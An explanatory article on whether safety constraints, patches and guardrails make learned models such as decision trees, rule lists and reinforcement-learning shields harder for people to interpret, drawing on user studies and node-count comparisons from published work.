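# Do added safety constraints make learned models harder to interpret?

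## What it means for a constraint to make a model harder to read

Interpretable machine learning is the branch of machine learning that builds models people can read, check and correct. A model is a rule, learned from examples, that turns the description of a case into an output, such as a patient's record into a risk score or a robot's position into its next move. Users usually want more than accuracy from a model. They may also require that a robot never enter an unsafe state, that a risk score never fall when a risk factor rises, that a lending rule treat two groups alike, or that a chatbot refuse harmful requests. Each of these requirements is a constraint, a condition that the model's behaviour must satisfy even if this lowers its accuracy or its reward, the score that some systems learn to maximise.

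A safety constraint might make a model harder to read, since an exception for a dangerous case is one more thing to read, but it may also remove accidental patterns that make a learned model confusing. Which effect is larger depends on the kind of model, when the constraint is added, and what "harder to read" means.

### Trees, lists, policies and networks

A decision tree reaches its output through a series of branching tests. A tree for pneumonia patients might first test whether the patient is over 65. If not, the branch ends in a leaf marked "low risk". If so, the tree tests whether blood pressure is low, and each result leads to its own leaf. This tree has five nodes, made up of two tests and three leaves. A rule list arranges similar tests as if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that applies determines the output: if the patient is 65 or younger, the risk is low; otherwise,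 if blood pressure is normal, the risk is low; otherwise, the risk is high. A decision set is similar to a rule list, but its rules have no order.

A policy maps each state of an environment to an action. For a car in traffic, the state might be the gap to the car ahead, and the policy might be to brake when the gap is under 20 metres and otherwise hold speed. A policy can take the form of a decision tree, a rule list or a neural network.

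A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, each of which adds up its inputs with learned weights and applies a fixed function to the sum. A single unit is readable. For example, it might multiply age by 0.04, add 1.2 if blood pressure is low, subtract 3, and output "high risk" when the result is above zero. But a network with 46 inputs, one layer of 100 units and a single output contains 4,801 learned numbers, few of which mean anything alone. Researchers therefore study large networks by looking for patterns in their internal activity rather than by reading each weight. They use tools such as sparse autoencoders, which express that activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

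### Constraint, patch and guardrail

A well-known medical case shows that a safety requirement can enter at different points. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones as outpatients. One learning algorithm produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But using the rule to decide admissions would have turned away people who badly needed hospital care.

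A constraint in training would have limited the learner to models in which asthma never lowers the predicted risk. A patch is a local change to a finished model. In logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, the patch would raise the negative asthma weight to zero or above. Caruana and colleagues favour a richer additive model, with one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, in which an expert can delete or redraw the asthma term. A guardrail is a separate component that checks or overrides the model without changing it, such as a rule that a doctor must see every pneumonia patient with asthma, whatever the score. For policies, a shield is a guardrail that lists the actions safe enough to allow in each state.

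The project had more accurate models available. On one of its data sets, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. The researchers still rejected the network. They knew several ways to repair the asthma error, but they could not inspect the network for similar errors, such as wrongly treating pregnancy as protective against pneumonia.

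These routes affect the reader's work in different ways. A constraint in training changes which model the reader gets. A patch changes one part of the model. In the asthma case the patch did not make the model longer, although patching a rule list may well add a rule. A guardrail leaves the model's length unchanged, so the length can understate how much there is to read. To know what will happen to a given patient, a reader must understand both the model and the guardrail, and know which one overrides the other.

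A person can therefore understand the model without understanding the whole system. The gap is wider in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026), which studies trees that decide some cases themselves and pass the rest to a black box, a model that people cannot follow. A person could understand every node of such a tree and still not know the output for the cases it passes on. Comparing such systems requires knowing both their accuracy and their coverage, the share of cases that the readable part decides.

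### How people measure readability

The usual starting point is simulatability, or how easily a person can work out a model's output by hand. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) treats it as transparency of the entire model, rather than of its parts or training algorithm. There is no standard test for simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) asked people multiple-choice questions about the output of formulas and counted the correct answers, while earlier work measured how far people's estimates were from the true value.

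Tests on people are slow, so most research counts parts of the model instead. For a tree, this is the number of nodes or leaves. For rules, it may be the number of rules, their average length or the total number of conditions. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) reports all three, because a model can do well on one count and badly on another. Nodes and rules are not on the same scale, so some researchers use a measure called decision complexity to compare models of different classes.

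For small classification trees, size is a good stand-in for how hard the tree is to read. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) put 98 questions to 69 researchers, staff and students in computing, about trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sorted animals into classes. Across the 11 trees that people rated for difficulty, the average rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves and 0.57 with the depth of the tree. Response times depended most on the depth of the leaf that a person had to reach to answer. A safety exception at the bottom of a rarely used branch may therefore make a tree larger without slowing anyone who classifies an ordinary case, though it will slow someone who is checking the whole tree. The paper warns against applying its results to large trees.

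Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, looked at which kinds of complexity cost the most. They wrote decision sets by hand for choosing the food or medicine of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could lean on prior knowledge, and analysed the answers of 367 online participants. The participants had three tasks:

- simulation: work out the recommendation from the rules
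- verification: check whether a given recommendation fits the rules
- counterfactual: decide whether the answer would change if one input changed

Lengthening the rule set from 2 to 10 lines slowed people by about 10 seconds. New concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that the reader had to work out, slowed them by about 20 seconds. Giving such a concept its own name and line made people slower than leaving it within a longer line, which the authors had not expected. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, probably because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. If the result carries over to safety requirements, a constraint that adds two plain lines to a model should slow readers less than one that introduces a new concept, such as a "safe stopping envelope".

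There is less evidence about policies. In a driving study in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), people predicted a policy's acceleration and lane changes more accurately with a tree than with a neural network, and they validated the tree faster.

When models are very simple, which form is easier to read also depends partly on the reader's profession. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) compared four forms of a financial model, and people understood all of them, with 92 to 100 per cent of answers correct. In 57 per cent of assessments, respondents from finance and risk chose a rule that gave only directions, while AI researchers preferred forms with points to add up in 72 per cent.

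### Where size misleads

A short model can be easy to apply and still make no sense to an expert. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, trained rule lists to spot early dementia from the answers to standard memory tests. One list had only three rules and a default. Its first rule classed patients as normal if they had more than five years of schooling and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street. A neurologist will see that this rule treats two signs of impairment as signs of health.

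The remedy was a monotonicity constraint. In a monotone model, the output never falls when a chosen input rises and the others stay fixed. Pazzani and colleagues applied the idea to single tests, so that the learner could use a mistake only as evidence of impairment and a correct answer only as evidence of health. They asked two neurologists to rate, from 0 to 10, how willing they would be to follow each of 32 lists, half of them learned under the constraint. One neurologist gave the unconstrained lists an average of 3.25 and the constrained lists 5.56. The other, who did not know the aim of the study, gave them 0.25 and 2.38. Ratings correlated more closely with the number of backward tests than with length. Both neurologists preferred the constrained lists, but two raters are very few, and the second rated both kinds low.

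*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) distinguishes between comprehensibility, justifiability and plausibility. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes in applying it, more justifiable if it violates fewer of the constraints imposed by a user's prior knowledge, and more plausible if a user is more likely to accept it. A safety constraint that matches what experts believe therefore makes a model more justifiable almost by definition, even when it makes the model longer. The paper also reports nearly 3,000 judgments on pairs of rules, which showed no general preference for the shorter rule. In two of the four subject areas, people leaned towards the longer one.

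A model's size can also be a poor guide to how well people predict its behaviour. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,250 people saw social media feeds ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without any description of the algorithm, and predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. People were right 85 per cent of the time when the algorithm followed a single familiar concept and applied it as they would themselves. For the other algorithms they were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Severe toxicity, as scored by a deep neural network, was among the predictable criteria, while the share of commas in a post's punctuation, a trivial count, was not. One algorithm ranked posts by writing quality or by the reverse of it, depending on how many likes they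 had, and that single switch was enough to put it among the unpredictable ones. Because participants saw the algorithms' behaviour and not their rules, the experiment does not show that toxicity networks are readable. It does suggest that a constraint which reverses a familiar pattern in some cases could make a model harder to predict than the constraint's length implies.

Being able to predict a model's decisions also doesn't prove that someone understands the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a study of 200 people, only 37 could correctly name the pattern behind an AI's decisions, and some participants predicted those decisions well without being able to name the pattern.

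### Why the smallest model cannot shrink

Size remains the measure that most experiments report, and one fact about it needs no experiment. Take a fixed class of models, say all decision trees over a given list of yes-or-no questions, together with a fixed data set and a permitted number of errors *e*. Let S(*e*) be the size of the smallest tree in the class that makes at most *e* errors. Let S_C(*e*) be the size of the smallest such tree that also satisfies a constraint C. Every tree that qualifies for the second search also qualifies for the first, and the minimum over part of a collection cannot be lower than the minimum over all of it. Hence

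S_C(*e*) ≥ S(*e*).

The two are equal when one of the smallest trees already satisfies the constraint. If no tree in the class meets both conditions, S_C(*e*) is infinite.

Suppose an experimenter trains a model with and without a constraint, and the constrained model is smaller. If it makes more errors, the experimenter has given up accuracy for the smaller size. If it doesn't, the unconstrained learner could have returned the same small model but returned a needlessly large one instead. These are the only two explanations if the model class stays fixed. Adding a new input or a new defined concept along with the constraint changes the class, so the inequality no longer applies.

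In the dementia study, the constraint shortened the average rule list from 4.65 tests to 4.30, with almost no change in accuracy on new patients (90.6 per cent without it, 90.7 with it). The inequality does not strictly apply to these figures because they are averages over 50 random splits of the data, but the likely explanation is slack in the learner. It adds whichever single test looks best at each step and never searches for the shortest list. This can leave a lot of slack. In another run, without a final step that trims and reorders the rules, the same learner produced lists averaging 18.63 tests, with only 86.0 per cent accuracy.

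Some newer algorithms look for the smallest tree with a given error. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) includes one of them, GOSDT, which optimises for sparsity and produces provably minimal trees. If a learner always finds the smallest tree, adding a constraint cannot produce a smaller one with the same error on the training data.

Many learners, however, minimise the number of errors plus a penalty for each leaf, rather than fixing the permitted error. The tree that minimises this sum can be smaller under a constraint, even when the search is perfect. In an imaginary group of 100 pneumonia patients, half are over 65. The younger half are all low risk and none has asthma. Among the older half, 40 are high risk, and the other ten, who have asthma, were low risk because they received intensive care. The patients may also have either or both of two laboratory findings, A and B.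 Of the 40 high-risk patients, 15 have only A, 15 have only B and ten have neither, while the ten with asthma have both. The findings occur in the same proportions among the younger half as among the older half. The constraint is that asthma must never lower the predicted risk.

| Best tree of each size | Leaves | Errors | Obeys the constraint | Total at 4 per leaf | Total at 6 per leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
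| Everyone low risk | 1 | 40 | yes | 44 | 46 |
| Age | 2 | 10 | yes | 18 | 22 |
| Age, then asthma | 3 | 0 | no | 12 | 18 |
| Age, then A, then B | 4 | 0 | yes | 16 | 24 |

Without the constraint, the three-leaf tree is best at a penalty of either 4 or 6. With the constraint, the best tree grows to four leaves at a penalty of 4 but shrinks to two at a penalty of 6, where it makes ten errors instead of none. Any penalty between 5 and 10 gives the same result as 6. Whatever the penalty, the smallest tree without errors grows from three leaves to four, as the inequality requires.

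The four-leaf tree never mentions asthma, so it satisfies the constraint. But it still calls the same ten patients low risk, because findings A and B together identify them. The two-leaf tree would serve their doctors better because it calls all ten high risk, even though those ten predictions count as errors when scored against the data.

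## Shields that block unsafe actions in reinforcement learning

In the pneumonia example, the tree needed an extra leaf to obey the constraint without making errors. With a guardrail, the tree would not need that leaf, but the guardrail may be far larger than one leaf.

Some of the clearest measurements come from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, collects rewards and gradually learns a policy that earns more of them. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) points out that penalising unsafe actions during training does not guarantee that the agent will always avoid them. A shield can guarantee this because it checks every action before it takes effect, both during and after training.

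The policy is usually a deep neural network, which people cannot read. The shield is usually a lookup table with an entry for every state. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) consider this table almost as hard to understand as the network. They explain only the shield, using small decision trees.

### How to compute a shield

To compute a shield, designers need a world model and a description of what must never happen. The world model lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state. It only needs to include what affects safety. For a delivery drone, that includes buildings and wind but not the address on the parcel.

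The strictest kind of shield is designed for the worst case. In the drone example of Könighofer and colleagues, this means the most harmful wind possible at each step. The algorithm starts with a set that contains only the states in which the drone has crashed. It then adds every state from which the wind could push the drone into the set whatever the drone does, and repeats this step until no more states qualify. With a wind from the southwest, for example, a drone just west of a building may hit it whether it flies north or east, so that state joins the set in the first round. The finished shield allows an action only if the drone will stay outside the set whatever the wind does.

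This can be too strict to be useful. On slippery ice, almost every step near a hole carries some risk. Rieder and colleagues therefore work with probabilities. They define the risk of a state *s* as the probability that the agent will break the safety requirement within the next *h* steps even if it follows the safest possible policy. The risk of an action *a* is the average risk of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

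risk(*s*, *a*, *h*) = Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × risk(*s′*, *h* − 1)

The sum runs over all possible next states *s′*. The user chooses a threshold ε, the highest risk that an action may carry, and every state then falls into one of four categories:

- safe: every action has a risk of at most ε
- critical: some actions have a risk of at most ε, and others exceed it
- dangerous: nothing has gone wrong yet, but every action exceeds ε
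- unsafe: the agent has already broken the requirement

Suppose the risk threshold ε is 0.075 and a robot on the ice can go only north or east. If it goes north, it falls into a hole with probability 0.02 and otherwise reaches a state with a risk of 0.05, so the risk of going north is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069. If it goes east, it falls with probability 0.04 and otherwise reaches a state with the same risk of 0.05, so the risk is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.088. The state is critical because only north is below the threshold, and the shield allows only that action. The same state would be safe with a threshold of 0.09 and dangerous with a threshold of 0.05.

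In a safe state, the shield allows every action. In a dangerous state, it allows only the lowest-risk action, even though that action's risk exceeds the threshold. In an unsafe state, it allows no actions.

### Why a shield needs a larger tree than a policy

A shield is a permissive policy, which is hard to draw as a decision tree because each leaf must list every allowed action, whereas a leaf for an ordinary policy names only one. Two states can share a leaf only if the shield allows exactly the same actions in both. With *k* actions there are up to 2^*k* possible lists of allowed actions, so a car with five actions could need 32 different labels.

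For example, a robot on a ledge ten metres long can step left, wait or step right, and a shield blocks it from stepping left in the first metre or right in the last. A decision tree for the shield needs five nodes: two tests and three leaves. A tree for a policy that walks right until the last metre and then waits needs three nodes, and a tree for a policy that always waits needs one.

Keeping one action in each leaf of a shield's decision tree and deleting the others turns it into a tree for a policy. At least one policy that the shield allows therefore has a tree no larger than the shield's, but a policy chosen without regard to tree size may need a larger one. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020) give an example in *dtControl*, a tool that turns controllers into decision trees. Their controller must keep all ten rooms of a building within a temperature range, and two of the rooms have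 heaters.

| What the tree describes | Nodes |
|---|---|
| Every allowed action | 17,297 |
| One allowed action per state, picked at random | 42,155 |
| One allowed action per state, picked for low energy use | 5,407 |
| One allowed action per state, picked to keep the tree small | 7 |

Picking actions at random gave a larger tree than the full permissive controller in all six cases where both calculations finished. A learner that picks actions for their reward is not optimized to keep the tree small either, so a learned policy could well need a larger tree than its shield. The seven-node tree is easy to read and keeps the building within its limits, but it cannot serve as a shield because it leaves the agent no choice of action.

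Requiring the best possible policy can also make its decision tree larger. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to cross a hillside grid to a repair site without hitting obstacles, with a 10 per cent chance of sliding south at each step. An earlier version of the tool represented the best policy as a tree with 33 nodes. The new version needs 21, because it leaves out decisions that make no difference, such as those for cells the robot never reaches. When the researchers accepted a drop of up to 0.001 in the probability of success, the tree shrank to five nodes, which send the robot up to the top edge, then right, then down. This route is slightly riskier because the robot may slide back into an obstacle on the way up. The tool doesn't guarantee the smallest possible trees, but in this example 16 of the 21 nodes served to avoid at most one extra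 failure in a thousand runs.

### Three levels of explanation

Rieder and colleagues represent the shield with three levels of trees instead of a single tree. The first level is a risk tree, which sorts all states into the four categories. The second level consists of action trees, each showing which actions the shield allows in the states of one critical or dangerous leaf of the risk tree. The third level is an execution tree, which shows why the shield blocks one action in one state. It contains the most likely ways that action leads to harm even if the agent acts as safely as possible afterward, with enough of them included for their combined probability to reach the threshold.

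In their introductory example, a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and a user asks why the car may not keep its speed. The risk tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The action tree shows that the car may only brake when the distance is below 5 metres. The execution tree shows that at its current speed the car would next be at position 5, and would then hit the obstacle within two steps even if it braked.

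The risk tree and the action trees reproduce the shield exactly, including in rare cases. This makes them more trustworthy than an approximation, but it also means that every exception adds nodes.

### How much smaller the explanations are

In their abstract, Rieder and colleagues describe their trees as "several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shield", meaning the lookup table. They also report the size of an ordinary single tree for the same shield, which is a more demanding comparison.

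The highway tests have two or three lanes, and the agent's speed is fixed or variable. The shield keeps the car at least 20 metres from other vehicles. In the taxiing tests, an aircraft must stay within 0.8 metres of the centreline and within 20 degrees of the right heading, on normal or slippery ground. The threshold is zero in all tests. The last column gives the combined size of the risk tree and one average-sized action tree, which is roughly what a person would see when looking up one critical state.

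| Setting | Table entries | Single tree | Risk tree | Average action tree | Risk tree plus one action tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Two lanes, changeable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 | 42 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 | 19.5 |
| Three lanes, changeable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 | 102.1 |
| Taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 | 27 |
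| Taxiing, slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 | 38 |

Most of the reduction in size comes from replacing the table with a tree. In the largest case, the table has about 400 times as many entries as a single tree has nodes. Splitting the explanation into levels then reduces the number of nodes a person needs for one critical state from 555 to about 102, a further factor of about five. In three of the six settings, splitting doesn't help, because the risk tree and one action tree together are larger than the single tree for the whole shield.

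The advantage shrinks further for someone who has to check the entire shield, such as a safety inspector. A risk tree with 57 nodes has 29 leaves, and every critical or dangerous leaf needs its own action tree. Rieder and colleagues don't report how many leaves are critical or dangerous, but if 12 are, and their action trees are of average size, the hierarchy has 598 nodes, more than the single tree. Their appendix gives different sizes for this setting, with slightly under 70 nodes for the risk tree and an average of 36 for the action trees. With those sizes, it would take 14 such leaves instead of 12 for the hierarchy to be larger than the single tree.

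For two lanes with changeable speed, the total number of nodes can be calculated from the reported figures. The risk tree has nine nodes, so it has five leaves. At least one leaf is safe and one is unsafe, so at most three need action trees. One action tree has 81 nodes, so two trees could not average 33, and there must be three. Together they have about 99 nodes, which brings the hierarchy to about 108, compared with 113 for the single tree. The hierarchy is therefore nearly as complex as the single tree, and most of its nodes are in one action tree.

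Even for a single state, node counts may overstate the benefit, because Piltaver and colleagues found that reading time depended mostly on leaf depth. If all the trees were as balanced as possible, reaching a leaf in the 555-node tree would take eight or nine tests, while going through the 57-node risk tree and then the 45-node action tree would take eight to ten. Learned trees are rarely balanced, and the paper gives no depths, so either form could require fewer tests in practice.

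The hierarchy does have an advantage that the node counts don't measure. Someone who only wants to know whether the current state is safe can stop after the risk tree. That tree also separates critical states from dangerous ones. A single tree of allowed actions might show "brake" for both, without showing that even braking is too risky in one of them.

Rieder and colleagues also tested how tree size grows in Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent must cross a grid of slippery ice without falling into holes. They generated ten random maps for each of several grid sizes, from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50, and set the threshold at 0.075. When holes covered about 4 per cent of the grid, the trees stayed small even on very large maps. At about 15 per cent, they were still far smaller than the lookup table. At 20 per cent, the trees grew because the holes lay close together, which made it harder to tell critical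 states from dangerous ones. Tree size therefore depended less on map size than on how often one hole affected the way around another.

### What the nodes contain

A large lookup table may also reflect how finely its designers divided up the possible states, rather than how complicated the safety requirement is. This matters most for quantities such as speed or height, which can take infinitely many values. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that divides the space of such values into a grid and uses simulations to work out which actions are safe in each cell. It then merges neighbouring cells that allow the same actions into rectangular regions, without changing what the shield allows.

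| Example | Grid cells | Regions after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a ball bouncing by hitting it | 1,430,000 | 2,972 |
| Keeping an electrical circuit within limits | 136,800 | 571 |
| Covering a distance before time runs out | 40,000 | 60 |
| Keeping a water tank from overflowing or running dry | 168 | 24 |

Some of this saving is trivial, because half of the cells in the ball example describe a ball that has already stopped, the outcome the shield exists to prevent. The tool also has to split some regions again to turn them into a decision tree. Still, merging made the ball shield's table about 480 times smaller without changing any decisions, which shows that the raw table is a weak baseline.

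A better choice of quantities helped even more. When Brorholt and colleagues described the ball by its mechanical energy and speed, instead of its height and speed, they needed only 1,300 cells, which they merged into 79 regions. The grids differ, so the two shields are not identical, but both aim to keep the ball bouncing. Mechanical energy combines height and speed into one quantity that determines whether the ball will rise high enough to be hit again. The shorter shield suits readers who know some physics, but others first have to learn what mechanical energy is.

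Rieder and colleagues' trees depend on similar help, in the form of tests that people designed by hand. One highway test measures how much room would remain beyond the 20-metre margin if the car accelerated. A reader has to combine the gap, both cars' speeds and the acceleration to work this out, but the test counts as one node, just like a test of whether the car is in the left lane. For three lanes with changeable speed, the researchers say that another specially designed test would make the risk tree drastically smaller. They leave the automatic search for such tests to future work.

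Each test of this kind makes the tree simpler but its vocabulary more complex. Kinská and colleagues likewise note that comprehensibility depends on the complexity of the tests as well as the tree's size, which fits what Lage and colleagues found about new concepts. A familiar idea such as "next to another car" may well be worth the added complexity, but we can't tell by counting nodes, and Rieder and colleagues have not yet tested their explanations on people.

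### What a readable shield leaves unexplained

Someone who understood every tree would know which actions the shield allows, but not which one the agent will choose. In a safe state the shield allows every action, and a neural network that is as opaque as before chooses among them. The trees explain the safety requirement, which may be all an inspector needs, but they do not make the policy interpretable.

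The shield's trees also explain the world model, which may be wrong. In the three-lane highway with changeable speed, the agent crashed a few times during training despite its shield, because the model did not match the simulator perfectly. A person reading the trees would not have found this mismatch.

A threshold above zero creates another problem. An action's risk is calculated on the assumption that the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards, but nothing forces it to. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of an agent that can choose at each step between a harmless action and one with a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Under the rule above, a threshold of 0.1 would allow the risky action every time, because one risky step followed by harmless ones stays within the limit. An agent that took the risky action four times would have a 1 − 0.9⁴ chance of disaster, or about 34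 per cent. The highway and taxiing shields avoid this problem because their threshold is zero, but the Frozen Lake shield does not.

Capping the risk of a whole run makes the shield harder to describe. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that for any cap strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can both enforce the cap on every policy and leave every safe policy unrestricted. They also find that shields which enforce the cap without blocking too much generally need a memory of what the agent has already done. In one drone-delivery test with a cap of 20 per cent, a shield with memory allowed about 66 per cent of the agent's choices, while a shield that used only the current state allowed 24 per cent. In a test on managing a device's power, however, the memoryless shield allowed slightly more.

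A decision tree that tests only the current state cannot represent a shield with memory. The drone shield also has to solve a linear program, an optimisation problem that is impractical to solve by hand, to decide whether to allow a choice. In this case, the stronger safety guarantee makes the shield harder to interpret. A memoryless shield can be simpler and keep the same guarantee, but in the drone test it had to block many more actions to do so.

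### A readable policy that still needs a guardrail

In the opposite arrangement, people can read the policy, and the safety requirement remains outside it. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a neural network to relieve overloaded power lines by switching connections in a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. They then recorded the network's choices in stressed states, where at least one line was above 85 per cent of its limit, and trained a decision tree to imitate those choices.

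The tree has 199 nodes, a depth of 18 and 100 leaves, the most leaves the researchers allowed. Most of its behaviour is simple, though, because one leaf covers 89.6 per cent of the samples and always gives the same switching action. The tree kept the grid going for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test runs, compared with 37 for the network and three for doing nothing. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the tree did better partly because the network had not finished learning and still chose some actions at random.

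But in one of the runs that lasted all three weeks, the tree briefly drove a line above 120 per cent of its limit. The run continued because the simulator allows short overloads, and the tree's high average reward does not reflect this one. The researchers conclude that a real deployment "would need guardrails", including filters that block certain actions, checks on what would happen if a component failed, and a cautious fallback for unfamiliar conditions.

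An engineer can trace any decision in this tree, which makes it easier to find the cause of the overload. But the researchers did not formally verify the tree, and being able to read it did not prevent the overload. Dmitruka and Freivalds have not built the guardrails, so nobody can yet say how much they would add to the 199 nodes.

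## A cruise controller that is safe, efficient and small

The power-grid tree was readable, but nothing guaranteed that it was safe. Designers can instead start with a safety guarantee and look for a tree that preserves it. Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019) did this for a car's cruise control in *SOS*, short for "safe, optimal and small". Their example gives figures for how much these aims conflict.

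### From a list of safe actions to a tree

The controlled car follows another car, whose driver may speed up or brake at any time. Both cars can go up to 20 metres per second forwards and 10 in reverse. Each can brake, coast or accelerate, which changes its speed by −2, 0 or 2 metres per second every second. A gap of less than 5 metres counts as unsafe. The controlled car should stay close to the other one without making the gap unsafe, so the researchers add up the gap over the whole drive and treat a smaller total as better.

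A program called Uppaal Tiga first computes a permissive policy, which acts as a worst-case shield by treating the front car as an opponent. A second program, Uppaal Stratego, then uses reinforcement learning to choose among the allowed actions to keep the expected cost low. Finally, a tree learner writes the chosen policy as a decision tree. Tree learners usually stop early so that the tree works on new data, but this one has to reproduce the policy exactly, so it keeps adding tests until the policy is the same for every state in a leaf.

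| Example | Entries in Stratego's list | Entries with a decision to make | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5,931,154 | 304,752 | 2,713 |
| Heating two rooms | 1,924,708 | 509,715 | 487 |
| Two water tanks | 23,182 | 23,182 | 1 |

The tank controller opens and closes two valves to keep the water in two connected tanks within limits. Its list is long, but the optimised policy takes the same action in every state, so a single leaf is enough to represent it.

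The cruise tree is small enough for the computer in a car, but its 1,357 leaves are too many for a person to read. Ashok and colleagues report no tree for a car that ignores the 5-metre limit, so we can't tell how many of the 2,713 nodes are due to the safety requirement. They do compare two strengths of the requirement. In the weaker version, the gap only has to be safe at the moments when the car chooses an action. In the stronger version, which the table describes, it also has to be safe at every moment in between. The stronger requirement more than tripled the length of the list, yet the tree shrank slightly, from 2,899 nodes to 2,713. It also made the car keep a larger gap, and the cost rose from 1,855 to 2,627. The comparison is rough because the stronger version describes each state with seven variables instead of five.

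### Why a leaf cannot go by majority vote

In most decision trees, a leaf predicts the most common label among its training examples, which would be dangerous here. Suppose a leaf covers ten states, and braking is safe in all ten, coasting in eight and accelerating in one. A majority vote would allow braking and coasting, so the car could coast in the two states where coasting may lead to a crash.

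Ashok and colleagues therefore restrict each leaf to "pure" actions, which the safe policy allows in every state the leaf covers. The leaf in the example would allow only braking. The car could then no longer coast in eight states where coasting is safe, but it would never take an unsafe action.

With this rule, the learner also doesn't have to finish the tree. A leaf is safe if it has at least one pure action, even if other actions are allowed in only some of its states. The researchers can tell the learner to stop splitting a group of states once it has fewer than, say, 100. If they set this number too high, some leaf will have no pure action, but they can detect this while the learner is building the tree.

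### Safe pruning

Another way to shrink the tree is to merge leaves after the learner has finished. Suppose a test has two leaves below it, and only braking is safe in the states that reach the left leaf, while the car may brake or coast in those that reach the right leaf. Since both leaves allow braking, safe pruning replaces the test and its leaves with a single leaf that allows only braking. The tree then has two fewer nodes, but the car can no longer coast in the states that reached the right leaf. One round of pruning does this wherever two neighbouring leaves share an action, and the next round can merge the new leaves.

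This doesn't work on a policy that gives a single action for each state. The left leaf would have "brake" and the right leaf, after optimisation, might have "coast". Braking would still be safe in both, but the policy would no longer contain that information. The two leaves would have no action in common, and merging them by any other rule could make the car coast where it has to brake. For this reason Ashok and colleagues prune the permissive policy first, use Stratego to optimise within what is left, and then write the result as an exact tree.

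| Cruise control | Nodes | Cost | Change in nodes | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 2,713 | 2,627 | | |
| No splitting of groups under 100 states | 1,929 | 3,030 | −29% | +15% |
| One round of safe pruning | 1,725 | 3,618 | −36% | +38% |
| Two rounds of safe pruning | 1,267 | 4,240 | −53% | +61% |

All four controllers are equally safe, but even the smallest tree is far too large to read. The smaller trees are less permissive and perform worse, because a car that is no longer allowed to coast in some state has to brake there and falls further behind. Stopping early worsened performance by about half a per cent for each per cent of nodes removed, compared with slightly more than one per cent for safe pruning.

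In the two-room example, some pruning settings made the controller both smaller and better. Not splitting groups of fewer than 50 states reduced the tree from 543 nodes to 497 and the cost from 2,096 to 1,989. Raising the limit to 250 states and adding one round of safe pruning gave 265 nodes at a cost of 2,071. Ashok and colleagues suspect that pruning helped Stratego by reducing what it had to search. If so, the gain was possible because the learner had room to improve, as in the dementia study.

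This result warrants caution for two reasons. The costs jump up and down between neighbouring settings, and the paper gives only one figure for each, so part of the improvement may be due to chance. The node counts also seem to be for the permissive policies rather than the optimised ones. In their conference slides, Ashok and colleagues give 543 nodes for the unpruned permissive tree and 487 for the optimised one.

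### Safety alone takes three nodes

Later work on a slightly different version of the cruise model, with speed limits of 14 forwards and 6 in reverse, shows how small a controller can be when it has to be safe but not efficient. In *dtControl 2.0*, Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021) needed 987 nodes for a tree that lists every safe action. When they let the tool drop actions while building the tree, three nodes were enough. The resulting controller brakes until the car reaches its minimum speed. This is safe, but because the minimum speed is negative, the car ends up reversing away from the car it should be following.

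When Ashok and colleagues instead picked safe actions at random, as they did for the ten-room building, the tree had 382,737 nodes, more than the 295,615 states in the lookup table. A tree that meets this one safety requirement can therefore have anywhere from three nodes to several hundred thousand, depending on which safe actions it keeps.

Dropping actions during construction works much better than pruning afterwards, because pruning starts from the leaves and rarely reaches the tests near the root, which the learner chose using the full list of actions. In dtControl, the learner stops splitting a group of states as soon as they all share one allowed action. A standard learner treats "brake or coast" and "brake or accelerate" as unrelated labels, although a single "brake" leaf would serve for both. The 2021 version of dtControl also considers shared actions when it chooses the tests, which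 reduced a helicopter controller from 221 nodes to 123.

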